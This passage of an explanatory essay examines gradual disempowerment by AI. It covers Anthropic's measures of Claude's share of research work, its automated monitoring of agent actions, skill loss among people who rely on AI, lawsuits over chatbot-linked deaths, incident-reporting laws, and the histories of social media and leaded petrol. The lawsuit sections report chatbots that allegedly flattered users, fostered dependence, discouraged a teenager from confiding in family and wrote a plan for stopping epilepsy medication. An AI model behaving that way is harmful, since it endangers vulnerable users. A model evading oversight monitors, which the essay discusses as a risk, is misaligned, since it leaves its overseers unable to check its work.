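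An engineer can choose the design and leave all the typing to Claude, so the share of lines Claude writes does not measure its share of decisions. Anthropic's second measure comes closer to doing so. It uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4, called "leads", in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Anthropic put none of the work at AL5.

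Anthropic's models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so any systematic error in how Claude rates its own role would affect the index. Bodkin and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the AL4 definition has the supervisor correct and approve the work without requiring the supervisor to understand it.

Another of Anthropic's measures has the same weakness. Anthropic's staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges success, partly by whether the user needed to correct anything. Users who stopped checking would also make fewer corrections. Claude's progress on outside tests makes it likely that much of the improvement is real, but the correction rate alone can't distinguish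 better work from less careful supervision.

Anthropic has also automated much of the supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, a monitoring system screened every action before the agents took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people read about 50 of them. If the filters work well, those 50 are the ones that most need a human reader. Somebody has to test the filters, because the people who read the 50 can't tell what is in the rest.

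Anthropic published these figures and plans to update them regularly. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company also intends to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. A yearly public record of how much a company delegates makes slow drift easier to see, even if the record doesn't yet cover understanding. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and added, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". This is one person's remark, but it describes what the fourth stage would feel like.

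### Working without step-by-step approval

Coding agents normally ask permission before they edit a file or run a command, but users can turn these requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users of its coding tool Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

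The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which may be the better way to supervise. The comparison is limited because people who trusted the tool from the start may have been more likely to keep using it. Watching for trouble also takes sustained attention, and by 2026 Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

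People do not always delegate more over time. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that businesses using Claude through their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of uses, while users of its consumer app did so in about half. By January 2026, Anthropic found that collaborative use had risen to just over half of conversations in the app. The difference between the two groups may matter more than the trend, because a business that builds Claude into an automatic process has usually removed the point at which a person would have stepped in.

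Public bodies also use AI to write, but outsiders can see little of how they use it. In 2025, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated from changes in word frequencies that AI had written or substantially altered nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by late 2024. The published text would look much the same whether an official had decided on every point and used AI only to phrase it, or had approved a draft whose emphasis nobody chose.

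### Whether the skill to check fades

An organisation can take work back fairly easily if its staff keep the skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence that staff lose such skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

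This was an observational study, and the fall has other possible explanations. The two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also became much busier, carrying out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so doctors may have been tired or hurried. The study covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, over two three-month periods, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or applies to trainees.

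The result still shows how loss of skill could be hard to notice. A doctor who misses an adenoma may see no sign of the mistake at the time, and the patient may not become ill for years. Researchers found the six-point fall only by comparing hundreds of examinations, and they had a baseline because the centres had recorded their results before they introduced AI.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students access to a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that offered hints prepared with teachers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results. How people use AI therefore affects whether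 they learn, and a school that looked only at practice results would have missed the harm.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar result among programmers in a 2026 trial, which Bodkin and colleagues cite. Developers who used AI while learning a programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging, and on average they weren't significantly faster.

The two trials are more relevant to the training of future experts than to the skills of current ones, since neither shows that experts lose skills they already have. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. A company could then keep its expert reviewers for ten years and find that it had trained nobody to replace them.

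### The case for delegating

People have always relied on others for work they can't do or check themselves. Passengers don't need to know how to fly a plane, and a city can run its water system well even if the mayor has never repaired a pump. Losing a skill is harmless if nobody needs it again, and often worthwhile if people use the time they save for something better.

Human review was never a perfect safeguard either. Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past the company's engineers and caused incidents on claude.ai. In April 2026 Claude also made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. If people had to do such work, most of it would never get done.

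Delegation can also be reversed. Programmers keep old versions of their code, and a manager can bring back human review by changing a policy. But restoring review takes more work as volume grows. To comment on 39% of its pull requests again, the company that He and colleagues studied would need its staff to comment on about 121 for every 65 they do now, unless it accepted a slower pace. OpenAI faced a similar burden when it rolled back GPT-4o.

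### Telling useful delegation from loss of influence

While everything works, an organisation that has delegated well looks much like one that has lost control. To tell them apart, someone has to create a situation in which they would behave differently.

Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this with *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor picks a finished piece of AI research and, at short notice, asks the people responsible to explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. They must answer without help from AI. At least one of them has to be able to explain each important part, though nobody has to know why a neural network behaves as it does. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they understand it.

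A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. The proposal is untested, and a failed audit would not show that AI was to blame, because software teams had code that nobody understood long before AI wrote any. Determining whether AI was to blame would require results from before the team began delegating, or from similar teams that use AI less.

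Understanding is only one part of control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, some of which track whether oversight keeps pace with automated research. In one of these, according to Bodkin and colleagues, an organisation instructs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its usual oversight catches the sabotage. Two practical trials and a question about cost bring the total to five observations that could tell the cases apart.

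| Observation | Useful delegation | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors pick finished work at random | Someone responsible can explain it | The people who approved it can't explain it |
| Testers plant faults in the work | Oversight catches about as many as before | Oversight catches fewer as volume grows |
| Staff work without the AI system for a week | Work slows down | Important work stops |
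| People change what they want done | The results change to match | People adjust their aims to suit the system |
| Managers want to restore human approval | They can afford to | Costs or competitors prevent them |

A bad result in one row would not be conclusive. A hospital might still control what its computers do even if it could not work for a week without them. Bad results in the last two rows would be the most serious, because those rows concern whether people can still get what they want.

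The figures from Anthropic and from He and colleagues' company mostly measure how much people have delegated and how closely they check what they delegate. They aren't enough to answer any of the five questions, so they are compatible with either column. A good result would count against the strong reading of the legibility-gap reply, because it would show an organisation keeping control of a slow and profitable change without an incident to prompt it.

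The last row also shows how an organisation could pass every other test and still contribute to gradual disempowerment, because competition might prevent its staff from taking decisions back even if they wanted to. Detecting this would require measuring human influence across the whole economy.

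## When slow harm produces deaths, lawsuits and reports

Researchers learned about flattery, dependence and delegation because they chose to measure them. An optimist can reply that such measurement isn't necessary, because a gradual change that affects enough people will harm a few of them so badly that a family sues or a reporter investigates. The developer then faces the kind of public failure that companies have corrected before.

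This reply relies on *tail events*, which here are rare cases of extreme harm when most people suffer little or none. Families have blamed chatbots for a growing number of deaths since 2024, so there is now some evidence on how well the reply works.

### The deaths and the lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a Character.AI chatbot, and that the company neither notified her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

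The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. By November 2025 the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Seven more product liability suits against OpenAI followed that month. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, described them in its *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) as the possible start of a mass action over chatbots.

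The plaintiffs complain about slow changes as well as final conversations. In their petition, which accompanies the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through a memory that accumulates intimate details, humanlike manners, heightened sycophancy, pressure to keep the conversation going, and constant availability. Millions of people who never had a crisis used the same features. So a few extreme cases have given lawyers a reason to challenge engagement optimization and dependence in a product's ordinary design, as the optimist would predict.

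State governments have since made similar complaints. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states each sued OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT's agreeable, engaging design leads people to trust it and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from sharing it with parents or friends. Florida had already sued in June.

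### Where the cases stood in late 2026

Character.AI and Google agreed early in 2026 to settle several of the families' suits. In October Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It had faced copyright claims as well as the families' suits, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company planned a sale by the end of the year and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. The app still had more than 20 million monthly users.

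The cases against OpenAI have moved slowly. In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them, including the Raines', and paused them until another judge could take charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) shows that in August the new judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop a federal suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. That suit now runs alongside a state suit about the same events.

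Much depends on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely partly on strict product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. If courts accept this argument, they could treat a sycophantic design as a defect. In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has told a Florida court that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

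### What companies and legislators changed

Companies changed their products without waiting for verdicts. OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, shortly before the Raines sued, so their suit can't have caused that change. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November 2025 it was searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents if a child indicated plans for self-harm.

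In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sex. Two months later Common Sense Media said that some of the protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune. Character.AI had made a more drastic change in late 2025 by barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The Los Angeles Times credits the lawsuits with prompting California politicians to pass new chatbot bills. The best known, SB 243, became law in October 2025, about 20 months after Sewell's death. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, such as referring them to a crisis service. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law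 on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive engagement. Legislators removed that restriction, which was the one aimed most directly at engagement optimization, before they passed the bill. They kept the duties concerning crises.

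### How extreme cases can reveal a shift in the average

*Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, explains why rare cases can be informative about everyone else. It separates the question of why one person in a population has a disease and another doesn't from the question of why the disease is common in one population and rare in another. The whole distribution of blood pressure was higher among London civil servants than among Kenyan nomads. A doctor who compared Londoners only with one another might learn why some had higher blood pressure than others and still miss why high blood pressure was so common in London.

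Suppose each chatbot user has a harm score, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Call a case severe if it lies more than 3 standard deviations above the original average. If the average then rises by *d* standard deviations and the spread stays the same, the share of severe cases is

1 − Φ(3 − *d*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a point. With no rise, the share is 0.135%. With a rise of 0.2, it is about 0.256%, almost double. In a million users, about 1,350 severe cases become about 2,560. Meanwhile the typical user moves only from the 50th to the 58th percentile of the original distribution, a change that few people would notice in themselves.

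The same small rise in the average has a larger effect further out, more than doubling the number of cases beyond 4 standard deviations. A hospital or newspaper could therefore see a sharp increase in crises while a survey of ordinary users showed almost no change.

In 1990, Rose and the statistician Simon Day checked whether real populations behave like this by comparing 52 groups of adults from 32 countries. A group's average predicted how many of its members had extreme values, with a correlation of 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.97 for alcohol consumption. Nobody has shown that harm from chatbots follows the same pattern, but heavy drinking is a closer comparison than blood pressure because it also depends on habits that people share.

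The number of severe cases can rise without the average rising. If the average stayed the same and the spread grew by about 7%, the share above the line would also reach 0.256%. Telling the two apart would require looking at the other users, because a higher average would leave fewer people with very low scores, whereas a wider spread would produce more of them.

ChatGPT's history contains evidence for both patterns. OpenAI gave its flattering updates to everyone, which suggests a shift of the average. But Phang and colleagues found that emotional signs stayed level or fell in most heavy users and rose in a small minority, which looks more like a change at the edge. We can't tell which pattern the nearly 50 crises fit, because nobody had counted such crises among ChatGPT users before the updates.

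### How a fix can silence the alarm

A developer that learns of severe cases can respond to those cases or to the change that produced them. Rose drew the same distinction in medicine. Doctors can find and treat the people at highest risk, or a society can reduce everyone's risk a little, for example by eating less salt. He thought treating high-risk people was worth doing but palliative, because it left the causes in place, so new patients kept appearing.

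In the example with harm scores, suppose the average has risen by 0.2 and the developer adds crisis detection that prevents half of the severe outcomes. Severe outcomes would fall from 0.256% to 0.128%, slightly below the original 0.135%. The average would still be 0.2 higher, and the typical user would still be at the 58th percentile of the original distribution, but anyone who tracked only deaths and hospital admissions would conclude that the developer had more than undone the damage.

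This would be a good result if severe outcomes were all that mattered, and crisis detection is valuable in any case. But it would also remove the evidence that alerted people to the shift. The average would then have to rise further before it produced enough severe cases to draw attention again. If the developer caught half of them, the average could rise by slightly more than 0.2 before the number of severe cases returned to its starting point.

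Some corrections affected more than the extreme cases. GPT-5 validated all its users less, and Character.AI's restriction applied to every minor, whether or not they were in distress. Self-harm searches, parental alerts and SB 243's referrals to crisis services are aimed at the extreme cases. Break reminders fall in between, since they reach ordinary users in long sessions but do not change what the chatbot tells them.

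More people may also be close to a crisis than the number of lawsuits suggests. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and that such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population. A chatbot could make many of them slightly more suspicious of their families without causing any crisis that a detector would recognise.

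### Whether delegation has extreme cases

Rose's argument applies most naturally to harms that fall on one person at a time, such as dependence, but quiet delegation can also harm people individually. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded money from people who had received welfare payments. Its software averaged their yearly income across fortnights, which produced wrong figures for anyone whose earnings varied. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, but it removed much of the checking that officials had done.

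Hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful demands. Some challenged them in court, and families linked suicides to the scheme. In late 2019 the government stopped relying on income averaging alone, and a royal commission later investigated. The optimist can fairly cite this as a case where people delegated too much and the worst results exposed the mistake, though that took about three years.

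The people affected had letters demanding specific sums, which they could check against their payslips. A benefits system that is slightly too strict with everyone, or a software team whose skills have faded, might give nobody such an obvious error to contest.

Gradual disempowerment fits Rose's model even less well, because influence is partly a relation among people, firms and states. If banks' software approved only sound loans, people could lose their say over credit without any borrower at the edge of a distribution being treated in a way that revealed the loss. Some institutions would probably hand over more control to AI than others, and one of them might fail early enough to warn the rest, but the warning would help only if the others could act on it despite competition.

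### Why one case is hard to attribute

Even when a severe case becomes public, somebody has to show what caused it. In its reply to the Raines, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT. Courts will have to judge that claim from the details of his conversations, because statistics can't identify what caused one person's death.

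Suicide shows why it is difficult to attribute individual deaths to a small increase in risk. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resembled the world population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, there would be about 720 additional deaths a year, far more than all the lawsuits describe. But the chance that any one of the 72,720 deaths was among the additional ones would be only about 1%.

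Some US courts ask plaintiffs who rely on statistics to show that an exposure more than doubled the risk, so that it accounts for more than half of the cases among exposed people. If *R* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people, the exposure accounts for (*R* − 1)/*R* of the exposed cases, which is more than half only when *R* is greater than 2. In the example *R* is 1.01, so every family relying on statistics would fail this test, even though the product would be causing hundreds of deaths. The formula can also understate the harm, because it ignores deaths that would have happened anyway but that the exposure brought forward.

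Estimating *R* requires comparison data that hardly anyone has. The New York Times investigation did not compare ChatGPT users with similar people who didn't use chatbots, and such people are becoming scarcer. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies of individuals would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since smoking could not explain why some people got it and others didn't. If nearly everyone used a chatbot, researchers would have the same trouble identifying chatbot use as a cause of dependence.

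The families therefore rely mostly on transcripts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer who died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a day-by-day plan for stopping her epilepsy medication over about 25 days and urged her to keep it from her doctors. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and according to the complaint, the level of the drug in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court, but they describe specifically how the chatbot's advice led to her death.

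The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, describe a more gradual process. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they say ChatGPT led him over three months from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius towards Nietzsche and nihilism. A student can discuss any of these subjects with a teacher, so it would be hard to say which conversation did the damage. The parents also allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody.

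The missed warning is much easier to explain to a jury than the three months before it. If other families' lawyers make the same calculation, they will tend to focus on moments when a company could have intervened, which will give companies the most reason to improve crisis alerts. Corrections could then focus more on acute crises, even though the original complaints describe a slow change.

States suing under consumer protection law may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because that law is largely about what a company told the public. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the eight states' claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. The states also want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, which could affect users who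 never had a crisis. A win would be a stronger example of slow harm leading to a broad correction than anything private plaintiffs have yet achieved.

### What counts as a reportable incident

Lawsuits depend on someone deciding to sue. Incident databases and reporting laws could catch slow harm more routinely, but only if the harm fits their definitions.

The AI Incident Database collects alleged events in which an AI system is implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Its editors classify harms that have not yet occurred or been detected separately, as "issues". In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) analysed more than 200 of the database's incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her framework requires a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. She warns that the database depends on journalism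 and over-represents cases that attract attention. She also notes that overreliance on AI in education and the effects of AI companions on human relationships rarely appear as separate incidents.

Journalists can partly overcome this by combining cases. Hoffmann notes that some entries group related events into one story, so an investigation like the New York Times's could put dozens of scattered crises on record together.

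The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has the broadest definition of the five considered here. It counts as an AI incident any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which AI directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including harm to the health of a person or group, violations of human rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and harm to communities. If such harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD calls it an AI hazard. Slow drift can fit this wording fairly easily. But the OECD's monitor finds its cases in news reports, and the definitions do not require any company to report.

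Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and providers of systems it classes as high-risk to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk systems must report once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A death like Bowen Wan's could meet such a test if the transcripts support her parents' account. If a system made a common problem 1% more common, probably no individual case would meet it.

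California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers much less. Developers of the largest models must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

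Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. More than 50 suicides, each after a separate series of conversations, would therefore not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions as amended, but it gives developers 72 hours to report, while California usually gives them 15 days.

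| Definition | Engagement optimization | Dependence | Quiet delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Only through an alleged harmful event | A crisis or death, but rarely ordinary reliance | A wrongful decision or outage, but not fading skill |
| OECD | Yes if it harms people's health; possibly a hazard before that | Yes if it harms health, including a group's | Yes if it violates rights or harms communities; possibly a hazard before that |
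| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Only through death, serious harm to health or a breach of rights | Only if it seriously harms someone's health | Only through a breach of rights, serious disruption or other listed harm |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only if a model escapes control or deceives its developer with grave consequences |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Much as in California |

California and New York wrote these two laws for catastrophes, so it would be unfair to fault them for omitting dependence. California's SB 243 comes closer to measuring it. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress, because detection had improved, or because the chatbot had gained users. It would also leave out dependence that never led to a crisis.

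## Can society react without an incident?

The reporting laws that cover AI would miss most slow drift. If a gradual change doesn't cause a death, an outage or anything else the laws list, society can correct it only by reacting to something other than an incident. Social media is the closest precedent, because its companies also used engagement to choose what people saw, and any harm built up over years.

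### How long the reaction to social media took

Facebook's News Feed selected stories for users from its launch in September 2006. In October 2009 the company made the default feed rank stories by expected interest, judged partly by how many people had liked or commented on them. In 2012 YouTube began favouring videos that held people's attention for longer, and in 2016 Instagram gave up its chronological feed. Users saw more posts they were likely to respond to, so none of these changes looked like a failure.

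Doctors raised concerns early. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a clinical report that warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media sites. The evidence was thin, and in 2013 Lauren Jelenchick and colleagues found no link between social media use and depression in a small group of university students.

Facebook's researchers later asked teenagers directly, and reported in a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The Wall Street Journal published the slide in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left the company. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already struggled with body image. It also said that for 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled with them thought Instagram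 helped than thought it did harm.

| Event | Date | Years after Facebook's ranked default |
|---|---|---|
| Pediatricians warn of "Facebook depression" | March 2011 | 1.5 |
| Internal slide on body image | 2019 | about 10 |
| Press publishes the leaked research | September 2021 | 12 |
| More than 40 US states sue Meta, Facebook's parent company | October 2023 | 14 |
| First jury verdict on addictive design | March 2026 | 16.5 |
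| Meta settles with nearly every state | August 2026 | 17 |

The verdict came in a Los Angeles suit by a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the risks, according to Duffy's *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026). It awarded her $6 million and was the first jury to treat social media apps as defective products, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her lawyers attacked the apps' design rather than the content people posted, and the families suing OpenAI are now attacking ChatGPT's design too. In July, the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) that Meta had appealed.

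Reports of Meta's August settlement differ slightly. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) describes a $17 billion settlement with 47 states, while Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes one of up to $18 billion that includes US territories. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Thousands of other suits were still pending in October.

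Legislators moved a little faster than the courts. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict ranked feeds for children whose parents have not consented, and Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025. The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before the session ended.

Most of these corrections protect minors. Adults still get feeds ranked by engagement, so the practice has continued despite 17 years of complaints. Society also did not react entirely without an incident, because the 2021 leak was a dated event that reporters could name and politicians could hold hearings about. But Haugen leaked the company's surveys of teenagers about how Instagram affected them, and she would have had much less to reveal if the company had never run them.

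Australia's ban is a better example of a reaction without an incident. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began working on a state ban in 2024 after his wife read psychologist Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* and told him to do something about it. The federal government passed a national law that November. The book was only one cause, since bereaved parents and a newspaper campaign also pressed for the law. But the book described a trend across a generation, and politicians acted on that trend.

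### The dispute over whether social media did the harm

Seventeen years is a long delay only if social media did serious harm, and researchers still disagree about that. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

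Other studies do find effects. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared US colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. They estimated that the effect was about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job. This is fairly good causal evidence, because students had little control over when their college got access. But Facebook had barely launched News Feed by then, so we can't use the result to judge the effects of engagement ranking. In a later experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which suggests that ranking holds people's attention, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

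Meta argued after the Los Angeles verdict that teenage mental health can't be linked to a single app. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence questioned at trial whether social media addiction is scientifically valid and blamed the woman's problems on alleged abuse by her parents. The jury disagreed, and it could be right about her even if the National Academies committee is right about teenagers in general, because an app might seriously harm some people without changing the average much.

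Optimism about gradual disempowerment depends on society reacting both in time and to the right things, and social media is weak evidence for either. If social media did a lot of harm, the reaction came about 15 years after the first medical warning, which is most of a childhood. If the harm was small, courts and legislatures have imposed large costs on companies over a minor problem.

### A slow harm that monitoring helped to end

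Leaded petrol is a more encouraging case, at least in its last years. US companies began selling it in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of poisoning from the lead additive, some after violent hallucinations, and newspapers covered the deaths heavily. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General investigated. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed under safety rules for people who handled the additive. The committee also warned that wider use over many years might cause less obvious illnesses.

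The incident led to a correction of the acute danger, but drivers kept releasing lead into the air for another half-century. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in 1973, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars would soon need.

From 1976 to 1980 a national health survey measured lead in the blood of nearly 10,000 Americans. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average level had fallen by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. People could not have felt this change. The Reagan administration had considered loosening the limits on lead in petrol in 1982, but the EPA tightened them instead, using early survey results as part of its evidence. In 1985 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.1 by January 1986. A ban on leaded petrol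 for road vehicles took full effect in 1996.

Other research added to the survey's evidence, including Herbert Needleman's 1979 finding that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Refiners also already had to sell unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters, which made the correction cheaper. Even so, nine years after the survey began, the EPA reduced a profitable, widely dispersed harm mainly because of measurements. This counts against the strong reading of the legibility-gap reply. It is much less reassuring that the 1985 order came 62 years after leaded petrol was first sold, and lead in blood is far easier to measure than influence over a society.

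### Effects that voters can trace

Political scientists have studied why governments respond to some harms and not others. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argues that voters can punish a legislator for an effect only if it is *traceable*. They must notice the effect, identify a government action that caused it, and see how that legislator contributed to it. Voters are more likely to notice large and early effects, particularly if their neighbours suffer them too. An *instigator*, such as a political opponent or an activist, can also help by telling them what has happened and who is responsible.

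Slow drift does badly on most of these conditions. Suppose a welfare agency lets AI decide slightly more cases each year, until after ten years no official can explain a refusal. Claimants may well notice, but they can't trace the change to a vote or a minister, because it came from many small purchases and staffing decisions. Arnold was writing about legislators, but the same reasoning applies to companies. People could trace Gemini's false pictures to Google within minutes, but if every employer in a city stopped training junior staff, no single firm would be responsible.

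However, Arnold also argues that legislators may act on an effect nobody has noticed yet because they fear an opponent will make an issue of it at the next election. An instigator can therefore do without a disaster if they have a plausible account and some evidence, both of which Haidt's book provided in Australia.

Paul Pierson, in an essay called *Big, Slow-Moving, and … Invisible* (2003), sorts social change by how long its causes and its effects take, and compares the four types to natural events:

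- a tornado, where cause and effect are both quick
- a meteorite strike, which is quick but changes the climate for a long time
- an earthquake, where pressure builds slowly and the result is sudden
- global warming, where cause and effect are both slow

Bing's outbursts came on suddenly, without a long buildup. Other failures build slowly before a sudden incident, such as a death after months of dependence on a chatbot, or an outage in a software team that has forgotten how its own code works. Gradual disempowerment could also end in something sudden, or it could stay gradual throughout, like global warming.

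Pierson thinks that his fellow social scientists study short periods, so they credit a recent trigger and overlook causes that had been building up for decades. Anyone who tries to learn from chatbot incidents could make the same mistake, because an incident is easier to date than the build-up before it. A lack of public protest is also poor evidence that people are passive, since discontent can build up for years below the level at which they act, until a minor event sets it off.

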